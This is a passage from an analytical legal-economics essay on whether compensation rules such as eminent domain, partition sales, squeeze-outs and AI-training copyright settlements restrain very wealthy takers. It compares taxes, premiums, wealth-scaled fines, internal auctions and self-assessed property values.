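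Pfizer's wealth mattered because a struggling city wanted to attract more investment around the company. Pfizer didn't take the houses itself, and it didn't need to be able to afford a large compensation award. A rich company can influence a taking in this way without paying for the land.

Redevelopment has often harmed poor and minority neighbourhoods. Between 1949 and 1963, American cities cleared large areas under the urban renewal programme. Of the displaced families whose race officials recorded, 63% were nonwhite, according to a figure cited in Justice Thomas's *Kelo* dissent and repeated by Mitchell and colleagues. The figure doesn't show why officials chose those areas. They may have targeted minorities, or looked for cheap, dilapidated housing, where minorities were more likely to live. The figure also covers a public programme of sixty years ago, not private developers today.

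Two disputes in Madison, Wisconsin, show how differently owners can fare in the same city at the same time. The University of Wisconsin wanted to replace a popular student bar with a music school. The bar's owners hired lobbyists and ran a publicity campaign, and newspapers covered the case widely. In 2010 the owners settled for $2.1 million, although an independent appraiser had valued the property at $1.1 million.

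Less than three miles away, the city wanted seven apartment buildings so it could build housing for older people. They belonged to four minority landlords and were in a neighbourhood with many low-income residents. The city had assessed the buildings at $2.27 million for tax purposes but first offered $1.37 million. After the landlords protested, it offered more, though still less than the assessed value. Two landlords accepted over $60,000 less than their assessments. The city's final offer to another landlord was $28,000 less than her assessment, and it threatened to condemn her building if she refused.

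Mitchell and colleagues, who tell both stories, concede that property prices had been falling and that the city's final offers may have been fair. Even so, the bar's owners received almost twice the appraised value in a forced sale. They had the means to make condemnation slow, public and unpopular, and the university paid to end the dispute.

### Books for training AI

Companies that train AI models copy enormous numbers of books, articles and images. Copyright normally gives authors property-rule protection, meaning others need permission to copy their work. But a company that copies without permission may only have to pay damages, which can look much like a right to take.

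*Bartz v. Anthropic* is the largest example so far. In 2024, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that training the models on books was *fair use*, which the law allows without permission or payment. He ruled the same for scanning printed books the company had bought, but not for downloading millions of pirated copies to build a permanent library.

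In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files and pay at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, before lawyers' fees are deducted. The judge gave preliminary approval that month. The settlement covers past conduct involving the works on an agreed list, but it doesn't license future training or release claims about what the company's models produce.

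The authors gave up their claims for money, as people do in most lawsuits, and another company that downloads the same files can't demand the same price, so the settlement is not a liability rule. Under American law, a court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. For 480,000 works, the total could range from $360 million to $72 billion, and the risk of the higher figure gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle.

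A very rich company might treat expected damages as a cost of doing business. A few days before Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books, the company announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors. The settlement came to about 12% of that sum. Without backing on this scale, Anthropic could not have paid the authors. Any claim that its wealth also made it more willing to copy the books would be speculation, since plenty of people without money download pirated books too.

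For training itself, the ruling left the authors with less than a liability rule would have given them. If training is fair use, the company has the entitlement and owes nothing, like the polluter under rule 3. Other courts may disagree, because one trial judge's decision doesn't bind them. Rule (2021), in *Entitlement-Shifting Rules*, warns more generally that governments can transfer many entitlements at once to benefit special interests. His examples include proposals to give drone operators rights in the air just above people's land.

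A *compulsory licence* would be a true liability rule. It lets anyone use a protected work on official terms, whether or not the owner agrees. American copyright law already has several. For example, once a songwriter has allowed one recording of a song to go on sale, other musicians can record it if they pay a rate set by a panel of judges. They don't have to negotiate over every song, and the songwriter gets paid each time.

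India is considering a liability rule for AI training. A government working paper proposed in December 2025 that developers should be able to train on any work they can lawfully access, and that authors should have no right to refuse. Developers would pay a share of their revenue, set by a government committee, to a central body that would distribute the money. Payment would begin only when a developer made money from its system. The proposal was for discussion and did not change the law.

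The case for such a licence resembles the case for condemning Guidacres. No company can negotiate with everyone who has written something useful, and a small company would find it even harder than a large one. A common rate could therefore help poorer developers compete. But publishers can negotiate for many authors at once. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book for a three-year licence to train an AI model, which they were free to refuse. Bargaining seems possible for books from large publishers, but much less feasible for millions of personal websites.

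A royalty based on revenue has the advantage that a company pays more as it earns more. But an author who objects to the use still can't stop it, and a developer rich enough to train a model only for its own use might pay nothing, because it would have no sales.

A compulsory licence can give owners more than money. In the 1990s American regulators required Novartis, a drug company created by a merger, to license some gene-therapy technology to anyone who asked. According to Guan, it could charge no more than 3% of the net sales price. But the licence limited how others could use the technology, and Novartis could ask them for access to their safety data and for licences to their own patents. Authors might similarly get a right to see how a company used their work or to exclude certain uses. However, each extra condition would bring back some of the bargaining that the licence is meant to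 avoid.

The table compares the five routes. The evidence is only anecdotal for partition prices, squeeze-outs and AI training, and for the influence of rich companies on condemnation.

| Route | Who can use it, and what they must show | Who sets the price | What the evidence finds | Did the taker's wealth matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition sale | Any co-owner who shows that dividing the land would be impractical or harmful | The highest bidder at auction, or the open market above a court's valuation under the Uniform Act | News reports of families losing land cheaply, but almost no price data | Ready cash mattered, and a richer buyer can acquire a larger share |
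| Squeeze-out merger | A controlling shareholder with enough votes | The controlling shareholder, then a court if someone asks for an appraisal | Individual cases with very different valuations. Small investors gain little from going to court | Mainly in buying control |
| Pipelines and power lines | A company with legal authority and, usually, official approval for its project | A court or jury if the parties disagree | Studies of public takings find both low and high payments, with owners of cheap property often doing worse | No study tests it. Rich customers can create the need for a line |
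| Taking for a developer | A government that shows a public purpose | A court or jury if the parties disagree | Urban renewal displaced many minority families. The *Kelo* development was never built as planned | Probably through influence and the promise of investment |
| Books for AI training | Nobody has a general right to take and pay. India has proposed one for AI developers | The parties in *Bartz*, or a government committee under India's proposal | One large settlement for past conduct, which can't show how a licence would work | It allowed Anthropic to pay. Its effect on the decision to copy is unknown |

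## Should taxes correct the problem instead of the remedy?

If a legislature wanted very rich takers to pay owners more, many economists would tell it to leave the awards alone and raise taxes on the rich instead. This advice rests on an argument by Harvard professors Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, which many scholars regard as decisive. The argument is a strong answer to complaints about how money is distributed, but a much weaker one to complaints about losing a home.

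### The same redistribution with more waste

In *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) start from the fact that redistribution discourages work whether a tax collector or a court carries it out. Suppose high earners pay 30% of each extra dollar in tax, and a legal rule moves another 1% of their income to poor people. They keep 69 cents of the dollar, just as they would if the tax rate were 31%. The legal rule therefore discourages work as much as the higher tax would, but it also distorts the conduct it governs, which the tax doesn't.

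Their main example concerns accidents. If people who cause accidents pay for exactly the harm they do, everyone takes a sensible amount of care, and accidents and precautions cost each person $1,000. If courts instead charge rich defendants more and poor ones less, the poorest people bear $500 and the richest $2,000. The rich become too careful and the poor too careless, so the average cost rises to $1,250. The example also includes an income tax, which takes 20% of income above $10,000 and tops up lower incomes at the same rate.

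Kaplow and Shavell restore the efficient damages, raise the tax rate to 21.5%, and increase the payment to people at the bottom. In the table, a negative tax is a payment from the government.

| Income | Tax + accident costs, if damages depend on income | Tax + accident costs, with efficient damages and a higher tax | Total in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$2,000 + $500 | −$2,500 + $1,000 | −$1,500 |
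| $50,000 | $8,000 + $1,250 | $8,250 + $1,000 | $9,250 |
| $100,000 | $18,000 + $2,000 | $19,000 + $1,000 | $20,000 |

Everyone is as well off as before and has the same reason to work. But if incomes are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, the government now collects an average of $250 more from each person, the amount the other rule wasted. It can return this money and make everyone better off.

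The same reasoning applies to takings. Suppose a house is worth $500,000 to its owner and $550,000 to a rich taker. If a court sets the award at $600,000 because he is rich, he leaves the house alone and the $50,000 gain from the transfer is lost. If the court instead sets the award at $500,000 and he pays a higher income tax, he takes the house and the government still collects money from him.

Kaplow and Shavell also make the more familiar point that a tax can reach all rich people and help all poor people, while a legal rule moves money only between the parties to a dispute, and sometimes the plaintiff is the richer one. They add that when a company pays higher damages, its customers and workers may bear part of the cost. Georgia Power makes the same argument about the price of land for its lines.

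The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The legal rule costs people more as their income rises, and they notice this when deciding how much to work.
- People differ in how much they can earn, but not in other ways that matter, such as how good they are at avoiding accidents.
- The activity that the rule governs does not affect how much people want to work.
- The government can adjust the tax to match, and does so.
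- The aim is to change the overall distribution of income or wealth. Kaplow and Shavell say in a footnote that they are not discussing payments people deserve for some other reason.

They relax the third assumption themselves. Yachting takes up a lot of free time, so heavy damages for yacht accidents might push rich people back towards work and undo some of the harm from the income tax. But a private jet saves time, so by the same logic, jet owners should face lenient rules. Even for yachts, a special tax would usually work better than higher damages.

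A trillionaire may also have little taxable income compared with his fortune, so an income tax might take little from him. Kaplow and Shavell note that a government could tax wealth or consumption instead, though it would then have to worry about discouraging saving. Their argument still holds with such a tax, if the government can collect it.

They also compare redistributive rules with an *efficient* rule, under which the award equals the owner's loss. Real awards are often lower than the loss. If the owner would have sold for $500,000, raising a $400,000 award to that amount makes the rule more efficient, so the tax argument gives no reason to oppose the increase. The tax argument applies only to charging a taker extra because he is rich.

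### What income does not reveal

Sanchirico (1997), in *Taxes Versus Legal Rules as Instruments for Equity*, accepts that courts should not set damages according to the parties' incomes, but argues that rules that apply equally to everyone should still somewhat favour people who are worse off. Income is only a rough sign of how well off someone is. Other signs include whether the person causes accidents or rents out apartments, and he thinks a government that cares about equality should make some use of all of them.

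His reason is that "mountains are flat at the top". An efficient rule produces the largest possible surplus, and a small change to the rule loses almost none of it. Suppose 1,000 houses are each worth $500,000 to their owners, and each has one potential taker. The takers' willingness to pay is spread evenly from $500,000 to $700,000. The table shows the effect of adding a premium to the $500,000 award.

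| Premium | Takings that no longer happen | Lost surplus | Extra money for owners | Loss per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5 | $2,500 | $995,000 | 0.3 cents |
| $10,000 | 50 | $250,000 | $9.5 million | 2.6 cents |
| $80,000 | 400 | $16 million | $48 million | 33 cents |

A small premium loses little surplus because it deters only takers who had almost nothing to gain, but a large one also stops takings that would have produced a lot of surplus.

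Kaplow and Shavell (2000) concede in their reply, *Should Legal Rules Favor the Poor?*, that Sanchirico's point is correct but deny that it helps poor people in particular. They imagine that everyone is equally rich and owns a yacht, but some owners are clumsy. The clumsy ones are worse off because they also damage their own rugs and cars. The tax office cannot tell who they are, but they cause more accidents than other people, so Sanchirico's logic implies setting damages below the harm to help them.

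If the yachts hit the boats of poor fishermen, the same logic still favours lower damages, with a more redistributive income tax to make up the fishermen's losses. It would favour higher damages if the fishermen were clumsier than the yacht owners. Which is right depends on how a hidden talent for avoiding accidents is related to a hidden talent for earning money, which nobody has measured. Kaplow and Shavell suspect that care may cost rich people more, since an hour spent on a precaution costs a $400-an-hour lawyer twenty times as much as it costs a $20-an-hour worker.

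According to *Reducing Inequality on the Cheap* (Liscow 2014), Sanchirico answered in 2012 that economists also know little about the best income tax, and that ignorance does not justify doing nothing. That seems fair, but near the most efficient award, a slightly lower award sacrifices as little efficiency as a slightly higher one, and a legislature cannot use his theory to choose between them without evidence it lacks.

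In takings, the most obvious thing income fails to reveal is how attached an owner is to her home. This is a good reason to pay a premium to everyone who loses one, but mostly because it makes the award more accurate, which Kaplow and Shavell would support too. Some takers may also be worse off than their incomes suggest, such as a farmer who badly needs a road across his neighbour's field, and Sanchirico's logic might lower the award they owe.

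### Giving the entitlement to poorer people

Liscow's reply is more practical, because it compares the waste from legal rules with the waste from taxes. He uses one third as a rule of thumb, an average from a 1985 study that put the loss on each extra dollar of tax at between 17 and 56 cents. He prefers a legal rule to the tax if the rule can move a dollar with less waste. *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (Hendren 2014) later offered a finer measure, with a separate cost for getting another dollar to people at each income level.

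In Liscow's main example, rich people own factories that pollute poor neighbourhoods. Under a negligence rule, a factory pays only if it pollutes more than the efficient amount, so it pollutes up to that amount and pays nothing. Under strict liability, it pays for all the harm it causes. It still pollutes the same amount, because cutting pollution further would cost more than it would save in damages. Switching to strict liability therefore moves money from the owners to the neighbours without changing the pollution. It shouldn't much discourage work either, because the rule applies to every factory whatever its owner earns. Liscow calls this a "zero distortion".

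He lists six conditions that make such a rule more attractive:

1. The two groups have very different average incomes.
2. People can't easily move from one group to the other.
3. The money moves quickly and people change their behaviour slowly.
4. The intended people bear the cost, rather than a factory's workers or customers.
5. The parties can bargain cheaply.
6. Society cares more about helping some poor people than about treating all poor people alike.

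Kaplow and Shavell's 1994 model doesn't refute this, because it assumes strict liability and covers only how large damages should be. *Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss* (Hemel 2024) provides a better test, because it examines when rules other than taxes discourage earning. Tall people earn more on average, so a rule requiring more legroom on planes would favour people with higher incomes. It would not affect how much anyone works, because earning more doesn't make a person taller. But earning more can change most other differences between rich and poor people. For example, someone who earns more can move away from a factory, and compensating those who stay makes that move less valuable. On Hemel's reasoning, Liscow's rule probably discourages work a little, though perhaps much less than an equivalent tax.

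The free transfer is also harder to make in takings. Eminent domain already requires the taker to pay, so the owner already has the right to payment that Liscow wants to give the factory's neighbours. Paying her more than her loss would prevent some worthwhile takings, as in the table above. Owners and takers also overlap in wealth. Some of the landowners in Solano County were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the taker may be a struggling town. A rule that favoured all owners would help many rich ones, and a rule aimed at individual billionaires would be close to the income-based damages that Kaplow and Shavell criticise.

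Liscow's argument is more useful for people who have no entitlement at all. He imagines a government using eminent domain to replace a slum with luxury towers. Rich people would pay far more to live there, near their offices, than the tenants could pay to stay, so the project passes a test that compares willingness to pay. Without compensation, the tenants face higher rents and longer commutes. Income tax doesn't account for eviction, so two tenants with the same income pay the same tax even if only one has lost her home. Kaplow and Shavell could say that a general transfer to the poor would help both tenants, but it would still leave the evicted one worse off than the other.

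### Transfers that never happen

The most common objection to the tax argument is that the taxes are never enacted. Kaplow and Shavell replied briefly in 1994 that the objection raises questions about the role of courts in a democracy, and that courts are unlikely to redistribute much without legislators noticing. In 2000 they left politics out of their analysis.

Their answer suggests that legislators who don't want redistribution will undo it whatever its source. Fennell and McAdams (2016), in *The Distributive Deficit in Law and Economics*, call this the "invariance hypothesis". It holds that politics allows only one distribution of money, and that Congress will use taxes to cancel any departure from it. If that were true, redistributing through awards would be pointless. But Congress would presumably also undo any loss to the poor, so economists could safely ignore distribution when choosing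 legal rules.

Fennell and McAdams think the hypothesis is false. They compare it to the assumption that bargaining costs nothing, which economists find useful but know is unrealistic. They call the obstacles to changing a distribution through legislation, litigation or regulation *political action costs*. These costs may be lower for a change in property law than for a change in tax. According to Ezra Rosser's review in Jotwell, they give three kinds of reason: legislatures do not offset every change, people do not respond with perfect rationality, and voters have views about the fairness of particular policies.

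Liscow's mixed evidence on court-ordered spending for schools and prisons suggests that invariance fails in some cases and may hold in others. Takings also provoke unusually strong political reactions. Forty-five states changed their laws after *Kelo*, and South Dakota banned eminent domain for carbon pipelines. A small change in the top income tax rate would be unlikely to produce the same response.

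This makes it easier to protect owners through property law than through tax, but it doesn't show that the protection would reach poor people. Voters who are angry about takings may be homeowners rather than tenants. A very rich taker can lobby over awards as well as taxes, perhaps with fewer people watching. Fennell and McAdams argue that anyone who tells policymakers to ignore distribution outside the tax system bears the burden of proof. That seems right where no transfer is expected, but a legislature that is ready to pass one should still follow Kaplow and Shavell's advice to redistribute through taxes.

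### Money and the power to refuse

Everyone in this debate has compared ways to transfer money. An owner who loses her home to a rich taker may have any of three complaints, and taxes address each one differently.

The owner may think the rich taker has too much money and other people have too little. The argument for taxes is strongest here, because if the government taxes him and spends the proceeds well, many poor people gain, most of whom will never own anything he wants to take.

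But the tax would do little to restrain him. Suppose the government takes 90% of a $1 trillion fortune. He still has $100 billion, and under the logarithmic assumption used earlier, a $400,000 award matters to him about as much as $4 matters to a millionaire. To make it matter as much as $40,000 does to a millionaire, the government would have to take 99.999% of his fortune, leaving him $10 million. A society could therefore redistribute a great deal of money and still have takers who ignore ordinary awards.

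Her second complaint may be that he paid her too little. A general transfer won't fix this, because it is based on people's income rather than their losses. An accurate award would fix it, and the tax argument is compatible with such an award.

Finally, the owner may object that nobody asked for her consent. Economists have a good reply to part of this objection, since money can replace the share of the surplus that a veto would have let her bargain for. A veto is also an odd way to redistribute wealth, because it works like a private tax on a rich buyer that goes entirely to one owner.

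But some owners want the right to refuse so that they can keep what they own. Ida Huddleston turned down $26 million in Kentucky and kept her farm. If the company had taken the land and a tax had then returned every dollar of its gain to her, she would have been very rich but without her farm. A transfer can't restore what the taker destroyed, or the owner's say over whether to part with it.

An award set at the owner's reservation price would cover all of this only if the owner has such a price and doesn't mind who decides. An economist might argue that if Huddleston would sell for $100 million, an award of that amount makes up for losing the farm. But some owners wouldn't sell for any sum, and others would accept $500,000 from a buyer who asked but feel wronged when a taker imposes the same price. An efficiency analysis could count such feelings as costs, but no court can measure them,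 and measuring them by willingness to pay would give them less weight when the owner is poor.

This last complaint is mainly about control rather than distribution, and it applies even when the taker isn't rich. The Browns would have lost just as much say over their home to a small utility. Wealth matters because having to pay an award deters most potential takers, which gives owners some indirect control. A taker who doesn't feel the cost isn't deterred, so owners lose that protection even if he pays in full and the tax system is perfectly fair.

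The tax argument shows that a veto is a bad way to help the poor, but people may want owners to have a veto for other reasons. The argument therefore does not settle whether owners should be able to refuse. The relevant drawback of a veto is the risk of holdouts, as at Guidacres, and that risk is easier to accept when a refusal disappoints one very rich person rather than a whole town.

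## Can compensation be designed so that it restrains the very rich?

In *Legal entitlements as auctions*, Ayres and Balkin start from the view that property rules and liability rules differ only in price, because a property rule sets the price of taking so high that hardly anyone will pay it. The price needed to deter a taker depends on his wealth. To restrain a very rich taker through compensation, a legislature would need a charge that matters as much to him as to other people, and that still allows the takings that liability rules are meant to allow.

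### A premium over market value

The easiest way to raise an award is to add a percentage to it. During the *Kelo* argument, Justice Kennedy asked whether owners should get "some sort of a premium" when their property ends up with another private person. In his 2014 account, Calabresi gives four times the market price as an example, though the transcript passage he quotes contains no number. The Court did not take up the idea and said in a footnote that compensation was not before it.

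*Restraining Eminent Domain Through Just Compensation*, a comment published soon after the ruling, argues that the Court should have addressed compensation. Market value leaves out moving costs, lost business and customer goodwill. Officials who don't pay for these losses may wrongly believe that a project is worth more than it costs, which is known as "fiscal illusion". A fixed premium, such as 20%, would correct part of this without making valuation harder. There is precedent for such a premium in the early American Mill Acts, which made mill owners pay 50% above market value when they flooded land upstream.

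Most people who haven't sold their homes value them above the market price, and a premium also allows for this. ALI CLE, a provider of legal training, makes the same point.

Some American states now require takers to pay a premium over market value. Indiana's statute requires 125% of market value for farmland and 150% for residential property, plus relocation costs and business losses (FindLaw, 2024). The 150% rate once applied only if the owner lived in the home. It now covers rented homes too, so the landlord receives the premium when a tenant has to move. Courts have tested the rule little, and the first appellate decision to apply it came in January 2023 (Inverse Condemnation, 2023). Missouri requires 125% for a homestead and adds a "heritage value" for some property that one family has owned for at least fifty years (FindLaw, 2025). It also requires 150% for farmland that an electricity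 company takes for certain projects, but exempts cooperatives. Missouri's premium therefore depends partly on who the taker is, but not on the taker's wealth.

India's 2013 land law goes further by adding a *solatium*, an extra payment equal to 100% of the ordinary compensation, as a minister told the Parliament of India. Together with another multiplier in the law, this brings awards to about two to four times market value, according to Bhatt & Joshi Associates' *The Compensation Architecture of the LARR Act, 2013*.

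The table applies such premiums to a house with a market value of $400,000. It uses the earlier logarithmic assumption and gives the equivalent sacrifice for a person with $1 million.

| Award | Taker with $10 million | Taker with $1 billion | Taker with $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value: $400,000 | $40,000 | $400 | 40 cents |
| 150%: $600,000 | $60,000 | $600 | 60 cents |
| Four times: $1.6 million | $160,000 | $1,600 | $1.60 |

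Even the highest premium hardly affects the trillionaire, but a much lower one can stop a town. Suppose the market value of each Guidacres parcel is $8,000, the same as the owners' reservation price. A 25% premium raises the total to $10 million, the most the town would pay. A 50% premium raises it to $12 million, and the town gives up its park. At four times market value, the land costs $32 million, which a trillionaire who wanted it for a garden could easily pay. A moderate premium is worth having because it makes awards more accurate. Raising it much further mainly deters takers with limited budgets, so that only the very rich can still take the land.

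### Charges that grow with the taker's wealth

A charge set as a share of the taker's wealth avoids this problem. With logarithmic utility, losing 5% of one's wealth reduces everyone's utility by the same amount. Suppose the law charged a person who took a house 5% of his wealth or the owner's loss of $500,000, whichever was higher. A person with $10 million would pay $500,000, a person with $1 billion would pay $50 million, and a person with $1 trillion would pay $50 billion.

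Some European countries already scale fines in a similar way. Under a system of *day fines*, a court chooses a number of days based on how serious the offence is and multiplies it by an amount based on the offender's daily income. Finland uses scaled fines for traffic offences. Calabresi adds that fines tied to wealth can give victims a "calibrated vengeance", because rich offenders suffer from them too.

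If the $50 billion went to the owner, she would become one of the richest people in the world because a trillionaire happened to want her house. It seems better to pay her what she lost and send the rest to the government, as with a fine.

A day fine is based on income, so like an income tax it may take little from a trillionaire. A charge based on wealth would take more, but only if officials could find and value what he owns. He could also avoid it by giving $10 million to a friend, who would take the house for $500,000 and let him live in it. To prevent this, officials would have to establish who really benefits from each taking.

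Charges based on the taker's wealth also work badly for companies. A utility with $40 billion of assets would owe $2 billion for a single house in the path of a power line, so it would rarely build power lines. Being rich doesn't make a company value a house more, so the charge would stop useful takings without correcting any bias.

Some laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, tie fines for companies to *turnover*, meaning total sales. This makes a fine harder for a large business to ignore, but turnover is a poor measure of what a company can afford. A fine of 5% of turnover would take two and a half years' profit from a supermarket chain with annual sales of $100 billion and annual profit of $2 billion. It would take nothing from a holding company with $1 trillion of investments and no sales, unless the law also set a minimum fine, which would have the same problems as any other fixed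 fine.

Calabresi's plan for national service would set prices based on people's choices instead of estimates of how much they mind paying. According to the Cato Institute review, he wants the same percentage of people from each wealth group to serve. One version would make service compulsory but let people avoid it by paying a tax based on their wealth. Another would make service voluntary and pay rich recruits far more than poor ones, which the reviewer doubts the public would accept. If too few rich people served, the government could raise their tax or their pay until the percentages matched.

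Applied to takings, this approach would raise the price for each wealth group until its members took houses at the same rate as everyone else. It would require no assumption about utility. But a government can adjust prices for national service because each group contains many thousands of young people. If only three trillionaires existed and one took a house, their group's rate would be 33%, and nobody could tell from that whether the price was too low.

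### Punitive damages

When someone takes or damages property without a legal right to do so, a court may be able to add punitive damages to the compensation. Calabresi notes that these can make up for wrongdoers who escape liability and can also cover value that the market ignores. In his example, an airline passenger may value her suitcase far above its market price, and extra damages can give it something close to property-rule protection.

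Calabresi and Melamed argue that the extra money isn't always a windfall for the victim. In their example, Taney sets a gun to fire automatically at trespassers. He knows the risk but can't bargain with the victim in advance because he doesn't know who it will be. Courts can reasonably assume that the gun does more harm than good and err towards charging him too much. The victim may also suffer more because the harm was intentional, just as a driver may mind more if someone wrecks her car on purpose.

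Whether punitive damages should rise with a defendant's wealth depends on the defendant's motive. Suppose a haulage company can save $2,000 by dragging a load across a neighbour's field after she has refused permission. The ground is frozen and the load does no damage, so ordinary compensation might be $1. If the neighbour is sure to sue and win, punitive damages of $10,000 would make the shortcut unprofitable, whether the company is worth $1 million or $1 trillion. The damages would not need to rise with the company's wealth to deter it.

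But suppose a billionaire drives across the field because he enjoys it. To him, $10,000 matters about as much as $10 does to a millionaire, so a court that wanted to deter him would need to consider his wealth. However, a jury that hears how rich a defendant is may award more, whatever his motive. This is close to the ad hoc redistribution that Calabresi and Melamed distrust.

A legal system might limit punitive damages to a multiple of the harm. That makes them more predictable, but it brings back the fixed price. If the limit were nine times the compensation, a trillionaire who destroyed the $500,000 house would owe at most $5 million in total, the equivalent of $5 for a millionaire. Without a limit, a jury might have to choose a figure in the billions, and the size of the owner's loss would not help it choose.

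### Making the taker give up its gain

A court could also base the charge on what the taker gained. Suppose a company takes a house for which the owner's reservation price is $500,000, and makes $600,000 from it. If the company must pay the owner $600,000, it gains nothing from the taking. It would do better to offer her $550,000 beforehand, which would leave it with $50,000 if she accepted. A charge based on gain deters a profit-seeking taker without requiring the court to examine its wealth, and it restores the bargaining position that owners lose under a liability rule.

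This works only if the taker makes a monetary gain that a court can measure. The billionaire in the earlier example would pay up to $95 million for a house he wanted to live in, but living there doesn't earn him any money. If a court could charge him everything the house was worth to him, the charge would rise with his wealth, but only he knows that figure, and he has an incentive to understate it.

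Gains are also hard to divide when a project needs many people's property. At Guidacres, the surplus is $2 million. If each of the 1,000 owners could claim all of it, the town would owe $2 billion on top of the value of the land. If they shared it, each would get an extra $2,000, but the town would pay $10 million for a park worth $10 million and would have no reason to build it. Giving the owners half the surplus would bring the total to $9 million and leave both sides better off, but the court would need to know how much the park was worth to the town. For a data centre, the court would have to work out how much of the profit came from the strip of farmland under the power line.

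### Letting the owner take the thing back

Ayres and Balkin propose a different remedy, in which the owner would also have an option: to take the thing back at a higher price. The taker could then take it again at a still higher price, and so on for a number of rounds. They call this an internal auction because each payment goes to the other party instead of to an outside seller.

Ayres and Balkin argue that each side usually knows only what the thing is worth to itself, and that the rising prices make both sides show how much they want it. In a model where the parties can't bargain and using the options costs nothing, they find that extra rounds lead to more efficient results than a single option to take.

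Compensation that rises with each taking might not restrain a very rich taker. In one example, the price of a house starts at $400,000 and rises by $50,000 each time the house is taken. The house is worth $500,000 to its owner, but the taker would pay $95 million for it.

| Move | Price | Owner's cash position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Taker takes the house | $400,000 | +$400,000 |
| Owner takes it back | $450,000 | −$50,000 |
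| Taker takes it again | $500,000 | +$450,000 |
| Owner takes it back | $550,000 | −$100,000 |
| Taker takes it again | $600,000 | +$500,000 |
| Owner takes it back | $650,000 | −$150,000 |

An owner without savings can't take the house back even once, so she ends up with $400,000. An owner with $100,000 can take it back only twice and ends up with $500,000. Each further round would earn her another $50,000 but require $50,000 more of her own money. She also takes a risk when she pays $550,000 for a house worth less than that to her, because the taker might not take it again. He gets the house for a tiny fraction of what he would have paid, because she runs out of money long before he does.

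Like an ordinary liability rule, the options can reward people for threatening to take things. A taker with little interest in the house could stop after the second move and keep the owner's $50,000.

Ayres and Balkin discuss two other objections from Kaplow and Shavell. The first is that if an object is worth at least $100 to both people but either can take it for $75, they might keep taking it from each other for ever, and perhaps come to blows. A rising price should end this. The second is that nobody can take back a stream after someone has polluted it. Ayres and Balkin reply that a court could still deal with future pollution by lifting an order against it when the polluter pays and restoring the order when the neighbours pay. A family could not get its house back this way once the taker had demolished it.

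### Letting owners name the price

Owners, rather than courts, could set the value of their property, an idea Calabresi and Melamed discuss in note 38 of their article. Each owner would declare a value and pay tax on it, and anyone who took the property would have to pay her that amount. Declaring a higher value would give her more protection but increase her tax.

The system deals well with holdouts. The last owner at Guidacres could ask for $2,008,000, but with a 2% tax she would owe $40,160 a year for declaring that price. Courts also don't have to guess how attached someone is to her home.

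However, owners won't always declare their true reservation prices. Suppose the tax is 2% and an owner thinks there is a 1% chance each year that someone will take her house. If her declaration doesn't affect that chance, declaring an extra $100,000 costs her $2,000 in tax and raises her expected award by only $1,000, so she will declare too little. If the chance is 3%, she will declare too much.

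Calabresi and Melamed thought the system would have serious problems if anyone could take property at the declared price at any time. Owners would bear the burden of pricing everything they had, and the award would include none of the surplus they might have gained by selling. Because Calabresi and Melamed were also considering accidents, they asked what would happen if people had to value their limbs. A man who wants $1,000 to accept a one in 1,000 chance of losing a leg might want more than $1 million to sell it.

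The system gives owners little protection against a very rich taker. At a 2% tax, a family that declares $500,000 for its home owes $10,000 a year. To keep out the person who would pay $95 million, the family would have to declare at least that much and owe at least $1.9 million a year. A billionaire could declare $5 million for an identical house and owe $100,000 a year, or 0.01% of his fortune. He could therefore buy much more security than the family, even though they might love their home just as much.

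The tax might make wealth more equal, as a defender of the system could argue, but it would not help a family much in protecting its home. Someone with $1 trillion of taxable property would pay $20 billion a year. If the government shared this among 100 million households, each would get $200. Other people could also buy his possessions at his declared prices, but few families could afford them.

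### When a large fine is only a price

All the designs so far let the taker go ahead if he pays. *Prices and Sanctions*, a 1984 article by the legal economist Robert Cooter, helps explain why this matters. It distinguishes a *price*, which is the cost of doing something the law permits, from a *sanction*, which is a punishment for doing something the law forbids. Living Economics' teaching page *Prices and Sanctions?* illustrates the difference with two kinds of fine. Many drivers treat a parking fine as the price of a convenient space, but a fine for drunk driving is a sanction, and drivers are not supposed to weigh it against the pleasure of drinking.

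The economist Steven Landsburg treated traffic fines as prices, arguing that a driver willing to pay $500 to go 25 miles an hour in a 20 zone ought to do so. He also complained about fines that rise with the driver's means, like Finland's. Liberty Unbound, a libertarian magazine, replied that penalties are not a price list, and that being willing to pay does not make a person welcome to commit an offence. Landsburg also measures benefit by willingness to pay, which makes a billionaire's impatience count for more than a poorer driver's.

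If the fine for a repeat offence is the same as for the first, with no other consequence, a person with enough money can treat it as a price, whatever the legislature calls it. Even a $10 million fine for taking a home would then work like an unusually high compensation award. The fine stays a sanction for a rich person only if paying it doesn't buy permission to continue, for example because a court can order him to stop or increase the penalty each time.

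Penalties that rise with each taking can eventually restrain even the richest taker. Suppose the charge for taking a house starts at $500,000 and doubles with each further house. Taking twenty-one houses would cost more than $1 trillion. But the first ten would cost only about $512 million, or 0.05% of a trillionaire's wealth, so he could still take a street. The same schedule would ruin a railway company that needed fifty strips of land. Doubling therefore makes sense only when lawmakers want to stop a kind of taking rather than allow it with compensation.

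### Limits that money cannot lift

The most direct way to restrain a rich taker is to deny him the legal power to take, however much he would pay. In *Kelo*, the Supreme Court said that a government may not take A's property for the sole purpose of giving it to B, even if A is paid (reproduced in UNC Charlotte's *Eminent Domain*). Justice Kennedy added in his concurrence that governments may not favour particular private parties when the public benefits are only incidental or a pretext (Open Casebook, *Kelo v. City of New London*).

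However, a rich taker may be able to provide a public benefit, such as jobs, tax revenue or a riverside park, and courts usually accept the government's judgment that these are worth having. Justice O'Connor objected in her dissent that large private interests could put most property to more profitable use than its present owners do. If economic development justifies a taking, the ability to invest a great deal of money helps a taker qualify.

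A stricter public-use test would also protect some very rich owners. In an earlier case from Hawaii, where 72 landowners held 47% of the state's land, the Court allowed the state to transfer land from owners to their tenants. A rule against every transfer between private parties would have prevented these transfers.

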